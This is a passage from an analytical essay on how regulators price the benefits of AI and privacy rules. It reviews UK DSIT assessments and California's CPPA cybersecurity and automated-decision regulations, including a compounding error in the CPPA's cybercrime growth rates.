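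The British papers give this argument only partial support. DSIT left the harm unpriced but still preferred an option that scored £351 million worse than doing nothing, and the deepfake offence is now law. The tilt is easier to see in the choice between a mild rule and a strict one. DSIT cited uncertainty about business costs as a reason not to create a central regulator, but it put no number on the benefits, which were also uncertain. Published assessments also can't show how many rules officials dropped early because the first estimates looked bad.

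The opposite view is that an invented figure is worse than none. In DSIT's discrimination estimate, the preferred option easily pays for itself at a 10% reduction, but at a 1% reduction it saves about £13 million a year, which is less than it costs. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, so the official who picks one decides the outcome, and officials who want a rule have an obvious reason to pick the higher one. Others may then repeat the figure without its assumptions, as happened with Detica's £27 billion estimate for cybercrime.

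This is a good argument against putting a single guess in the total, but it applies equally to costs. If a lack of evidence rules out the 10% reduction in discrimination, it should also rule out the assumption that 10% of businesses using AI would act on the rules, and the −£351.1 million would then have to be dropped too.

Some critics reject pricing altogether. In their 2004 book *Priceless*, the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argue that pricing life and health distorts what people care about. Their objection has some force for child abuse images, where a price would probably add little to the case for a ban. It is much weaker for fraud, since most people would accept money as a reasonable measure of at least part of the harm.

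The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, favours break-even analysis when agencies cannot price a benefit. The method suits the 2023 assessment fairly well, because the threshold is low for the preferred option and high for the central regulator. It helps little when the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range, and officials then need at least a range for the harm itself, as California's regulators had for their privacy rules.

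Officials can also leave out the net total. For the Online Safety Act, the Regulatory Policy Committee records an indicative cost to business of £263 million a year and an overall net present value of "Not quantified". The government's estimate for cyberstalking, £2,176 million over ten years, comes to about £250 million a year at most, so the law would have to reduce other harms to cover its cost even if it ended cyberstalking completely. Readers can work that out from the two figures without a net total. DSIT could similarly have printed the preferred option's cost of £44.8 million a year next to the £41 million of harm it had to prevent on the first page of the 2023 assessment.

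## A rule that priced avoided harm: California's privacy regulations

Unlike the British officials, California's privacy regulator put a dollar value on the harm its rules would prevent. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) estimated that a package of rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions would save almost $19 billion a year and cost about $1 billion a year. Most of that saving comes from an arithmetical error, and none of it comes from the rules on automated decisions.

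### What the rules require

Voters created the agency in 2020 to implement the state's consumer privacy law. FPF (2025), a privacy research organisation, summarises two of businesses' main duties. A business must complete a cybersecurity audit every year if its use of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' security. If the use poses a significant risk to their privacy, the business must assess that risk before the use begins and report to the agency.

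The package also covers automated decision-making technology, meaning software that wholly or largely replaces human judgement. A business that uses it for a significant decision, such as whom to hire, must tell people beforehand, explain the result if they ask, and in most cases let them opt out.

State officials approved the rules in September 2025 (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 2027 to comply with those on automated decisions, and the audits will be phased in by April 2030.

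California requires an economic assessment of any rule whose impact exceeds $50 million in a 12-month period. The privacy regulations would cost businesses an estimated $3.5 billion in the first year. According to the CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the state's standard form for new rules, the law encourages agencies to estimate benefits in dollars but does not specifically require it.

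### From reported losses to avoided losses

The agency hired economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento. Their *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the losses Californians reported to the FBI from 2016 to 2023. The economists picked seven crimes that audits and risk assessments should reduce: business email compromise, corporate data breaches, identity theft, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number.

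They calculated how fast the losses from each crime had grown and extended the trend to 2036. They then scaled the result up for unreported losses and assumed that the rules would prevent a fixed share of the total:

$$\text{avoided losses} = \frac{\text{reported losses}}{0.20} \times 0.126$$

| Step | 2027 | 2036 | Source of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses without the rules | $2.4 billion | $105.2 billion | FBI complaints, extended at past growth rates |
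| All losses, if victims report 20% | $12.0 billion | $526 billion | FBI finding about victims of the Hive ransomware gang |
| Losses avoided, at 12.6% | $1.5 billion | $66.3 billion | IBM survey of data breaches |

The 12.6% comes from IBM's 2023 survey of organisations around the world that had suffered a data breach. Breaches cost organisations that were badly out of compliance with security rules an average of $5.05 million, which was $560,000, or 12.6%, above the average for all breaches. Behnke and colleagues used this difference as a conservative estimate of what the Californian rules would save.

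Dividing by 20% and multiplying by 12.6% is the same as multiplying by 0.63, so the method yields 63 cents of benefit from the rules for every dollar of reported loss. The rest of the estimate depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

### The benefits beside the costs

CPPA's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* lists the costs and benefits of the early years.

| Year | Cost | Priced benefit |
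|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2028 | $0.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2029 | $0.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2030 | $0.8 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 2036 | About $0.5 billion | $66.3 billion |
| Average over ten years | $1.0 billion | $18.6 billion |

The benefits arrive late in the period, which the average does not show. They total $186 billion over ten years, with more than a third of that in 2036 alone. CPPA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) nevertheless describes the figures for both 2027 and 2036 as conservative.

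The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the work before the agency proposed the rules. It generally agreed with the method but asked why investment in the state would rise by nearly 36% by 2036, and why the effect on the state's output would swing from a loss of nearly $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion. Those results came from feeding the avoided losses into a model of California's economy, so avoided losses that grew too fast would explain them. The department did not question that growth rate in its letter.

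### The error in the growth rate

Two consultants at Capitol Matrix Consulting did question it, in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024). They wrote for the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members would have to pay for the audits. The chamber campaigned against the rules and argues in *California Privacy Protection Agency Seeks to Advance Proposed Regulations* that they exceed the powers voters gave the agency. The chamber's interest is a reason to check the consultants' arithmetic, which anyone can do from the published figures.

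Behnke and colleagues divided the total growth of each crime by the number of years. Their rate for business email compromise implies that losses rose by 358% between 2016 and 2023, to about 4.6 times their starting level. Dividing 358% by eight gives 44.8% a year, which would be a reasonable average if losses rose by the same dollar amount every year, but the forecast compounds it. Compounding 44.8% over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 would have multiplied losses by 13, nearly three times the implied 4.6.

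The rate that reproduces the actual increase is

$$\left(\frac{L_{2023}}{L_{2016}}\right)^{1/7} - 1 = 4.58^{1/7} - 1 = 24.3\%$$

where *L* is the loss in each year. The exponent is a seventh because eight years of data contain only seven years of growth.

| Crime | Yearly growth in the assessment | Compound growth that fits the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate data breach | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| Business email compromise | 44.8% | 24.3% |
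| SIM swapping | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Ransomware | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| Botnets | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Identity theft | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| Malware | −12.0% | −36.0% |

Genest and Williams calculate that the corrected rates reduce the reported losses for 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. Working backwards from the assessment's published totals and rates gives almost the same answer, so the criticism is right.

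They make a smaller mistake in the next step, where they put the avoided losses in 2036 at $6.7 billion, but $9.2 billion multiplied by 0.63 is $5.8 billion. This error makes the rules look slightly better than they should, which goes against their client's interest.

### Whether the rules still pass

Genest and Williams conclude that the rules would probably cause a net loss, but correcting the growth error alone does not show this. If losses grow by about 25% a year to reach $9.2 billion in 2036, the avoided losses over ten years come to roughly $26 billion, a seventh of the published figure but still well above the original ten-year cost of $9.7 billion. Their conclusion therefore depends on the two other inputs.

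| Assumptions | Avoided losses in 2036 | Avoided losses over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $66.3 billion | $186 billion |
| Corrected growth | $5.8 billion | $26 billion |
| Corrected growth, 5% of losses avoided | $2.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Corrected growth, no allowance for unreported losses | $1.2 billion | $5 billion |

The consultants object that the 20% reporting rate comes from ransomware, which accounted for only 1% of the reported losses from the seven crimes in 2023. The rate is also the share of victims who report, not the share of losses reported, and unreported losses tend to be smaller. The right multiplier is probably between one and five, and the rules cover their original cost only if the multiplier is about two or more.

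The 12.6% figure is weaker still. It compares badly non-compliant organisations with the average organisation, so it has little bearing on firms that already follow the law. Firms that neglect the rules may be badly run in other ways that make breaches expensive. IBM also measured the cost of data breaches, whereas most of the reported losses are payments lost to business email compromise.

Academic research offers only indirect support. Behnke and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Steinbart and others, which found that companies detect more security incidents when their internal auditors and security staff work well together. Genest and Williams reply that the study did not measure the quality of audits, and that another study the assessment cites, by Slapnicar and others, found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks. Genest and Williams go too far in saying that both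 studies contradict the assessment, because audits could still make attacks less damaging, but neither study supports a figure of 12.6%.

Two further assumptions, which the consultants do not discuss, raise the estimated benefit. Behnke and colleagues assume that all the reported losses fell on businesses covered by the privacy law, although individuals and small firms also report these crimes. They also assume that all 52,326 covered businesses do risk assessments when they estimate the benefit, but their first-year cost of $207 million averages scenarios in which a quarter, half or all of those businesses do them. Counting only audits, which apply to 25,167 businesses, reduces the avoided losses in 2036 from $66.3 billion to about $32 billion, before any correction to the growth rate.

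Genest and Williams also argue that the cost estimates are too low. The hourly wages leave out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, and the assessment omits companies outside California that sell to Californians. CPPA replied that state law requires it to consider only businesses with a physical presence in California. That may be all the assessment had to include, but some customers in California would still pay higher prices if outside companies passed on their costs or left the market.

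### The revised estimate

The agency narrowed the rules in May 2025. CPPA's later *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* halves the estimated ten-year cost and raises the estimated benefit by half.

| | 2024 assessment | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefit in the first year | $1.5 billion (2027) | $1.0 billion (2028) |
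| Benefit in the tenth year | $66.3 billion (2036) | $111 billion (2037) |
| Benefit over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |

The agency gave two reasons for the lower cost. It expects audits to take 25% fewer hours because it removed some paperwork. It also cut the hours by 30% for every firm, on the grounds that the law already requires reasonable security and all firms should be following a recognised framework. But if firms already do that, an audit will find fewer weaknesses to fix and prevent fewer crimes. The agency did not reduce its estimate of the benefit to match.

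The agency appears to have raised its benefit estimate by keeping the old growth rates and moving the ten-year period forward by a year. This explanation is simpler and fits the numbers better than the agency's own, which is the "cumulative and ongoing reduction in cybercrimes" once the rules are fully in force. The old estimate covered 2027 to 2036, and the new one covers 2028 to 2037. Benefits in the old estimate grew by an average of 52% a year, so one more year of growth would have taken them from $66.3 billion in 2036 to about $101 billion in 2037. Dropping 2027 and adding 2037 would have raised the ten-year total from $186 billion to about $285 billion, almost exactly the new figure.

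The new series grows by about 69% a year, faster than the old one, because it starts lower. The phased introduction of audits can justify some of the faster growth. It reduced the benefit expected in 2028 from $2.2 billion to $1.0 billion, and benefits should catch up as more firms come under the rules. If they caught up fully and cybercrime losses then grew by 26% a year, as losses reported to the FBI did in 2025, the benefit in 2037 would be about $18 billion, a sixth of the agency's figure.

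The rest is hard to justify. Savings of $111 billion are more than five times the losses from all internet crime that victims nationwide reported to the FBI in 2025. If those savings are 12.6% of losses, total losses would be about $880 billion, or nearly $17 million a year for each covered business. GovAI's estimate for cybercrime worldwide is about $500 billion.

Better audits could prevent a growing share of losses as firms fix more weaknesses, but even preventing every loss would not produce the projected benefits. With the corrected growth rates, losses in 2037, including unreported ones, total about $58 billion, and the projected benefits for that year are nearly twice that.

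AI could make cybercrime grow faster, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated that giving everyone access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would raise the world's cybercrime costs by 13.6%, while the old series requires growth of about 52% every year. Genest and Williams also point out that businesses facing such losses would spend heavily on security whatever the state required, and a proper baseline has to include that spending.

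Recent data suggest that even the corrected rates may be too high. Across the United States, reported losses from business email compromise grew by less than 4% a year from 2022 to 2025. The assessment assumed annual growth of almost 45% for the same crime in California.

In its replies to the second round of public comments, which followed the May 2025 changes, the agency argued that the benefits greatly outweigh the costs and put the net gain at $277 billion. It did not mention the growth rate in its replies about cost or in the final statement's explanation of the new benefit figures.

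The revision also made the comparison with other options misleading.

| Option | Cost over ten years | Priced benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Less strict rules | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Approved rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Stricter rules | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

In these figures, the approved rules cost less than a weaker version and prevent more crime than a stronger one. The $186 billion is the total for the rules as first proposed. In 2024 the agency said it lacked the information to estimate any extra benefit from stricter rules. The agency seems to have updated only the middle row, so the table compares estimates made on different assumptions.

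The error probably did not determine whether California would have audits, because the privacy law requires the agency to mandate annual audits. The agency had more room to choose which businesses to cover and what an audit should contain, and a comparison of options should inform those choices.

### The AI provisions have no priced benefit

All of the priced benefit comes from audits and risk assessments. Behnke and colleagues found no data for pricing the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so they describe them in words: people would have more control over their information, and businesses would discriminate less and make better decisions with more accurate data. They also do not price the anxiety and stress of identity theft, and they say that the vast majority of the expected benefits cannot be quantified.

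The 2024 assessment did estimate the costs of the same provisions, at $835 million in the first year and between $125 million and $250 million in each later year, or $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years. Assessed alone, the provisions would have shown a net cost, as British rules on AI and intimate images did. That loss isn't visible in the package's total because the cybercrime savings outweigh it.

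Omitting a value for the benefit also made weakening the provisions look harmless. In the May 2025 changes, the agency limited them to significant decisions that software makes with little or no human involvement. It estimated that only 5,233 businesses, 10% of those covered by the privacy law, would have to comply, and the estimated ten-year cost fell to $448 million. It also removed references to deepfakes from the list of activities that require a risk assessment. Some people lost protection as a result, but the estimate included only the savings to businesses.

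A break-even calculation would have been more informative. The provisions cost $448 million over ten years, so to break even they have to prevent about $45 million of harm a year, or a little over $1 for each of California's roughly 39 million residents. The agency could have converted that amount into a number of unfair refusals of jobs, loans or housing. If each refusal costs the applicant $5,000, the provisions would have to prevent about 9,000 a year.
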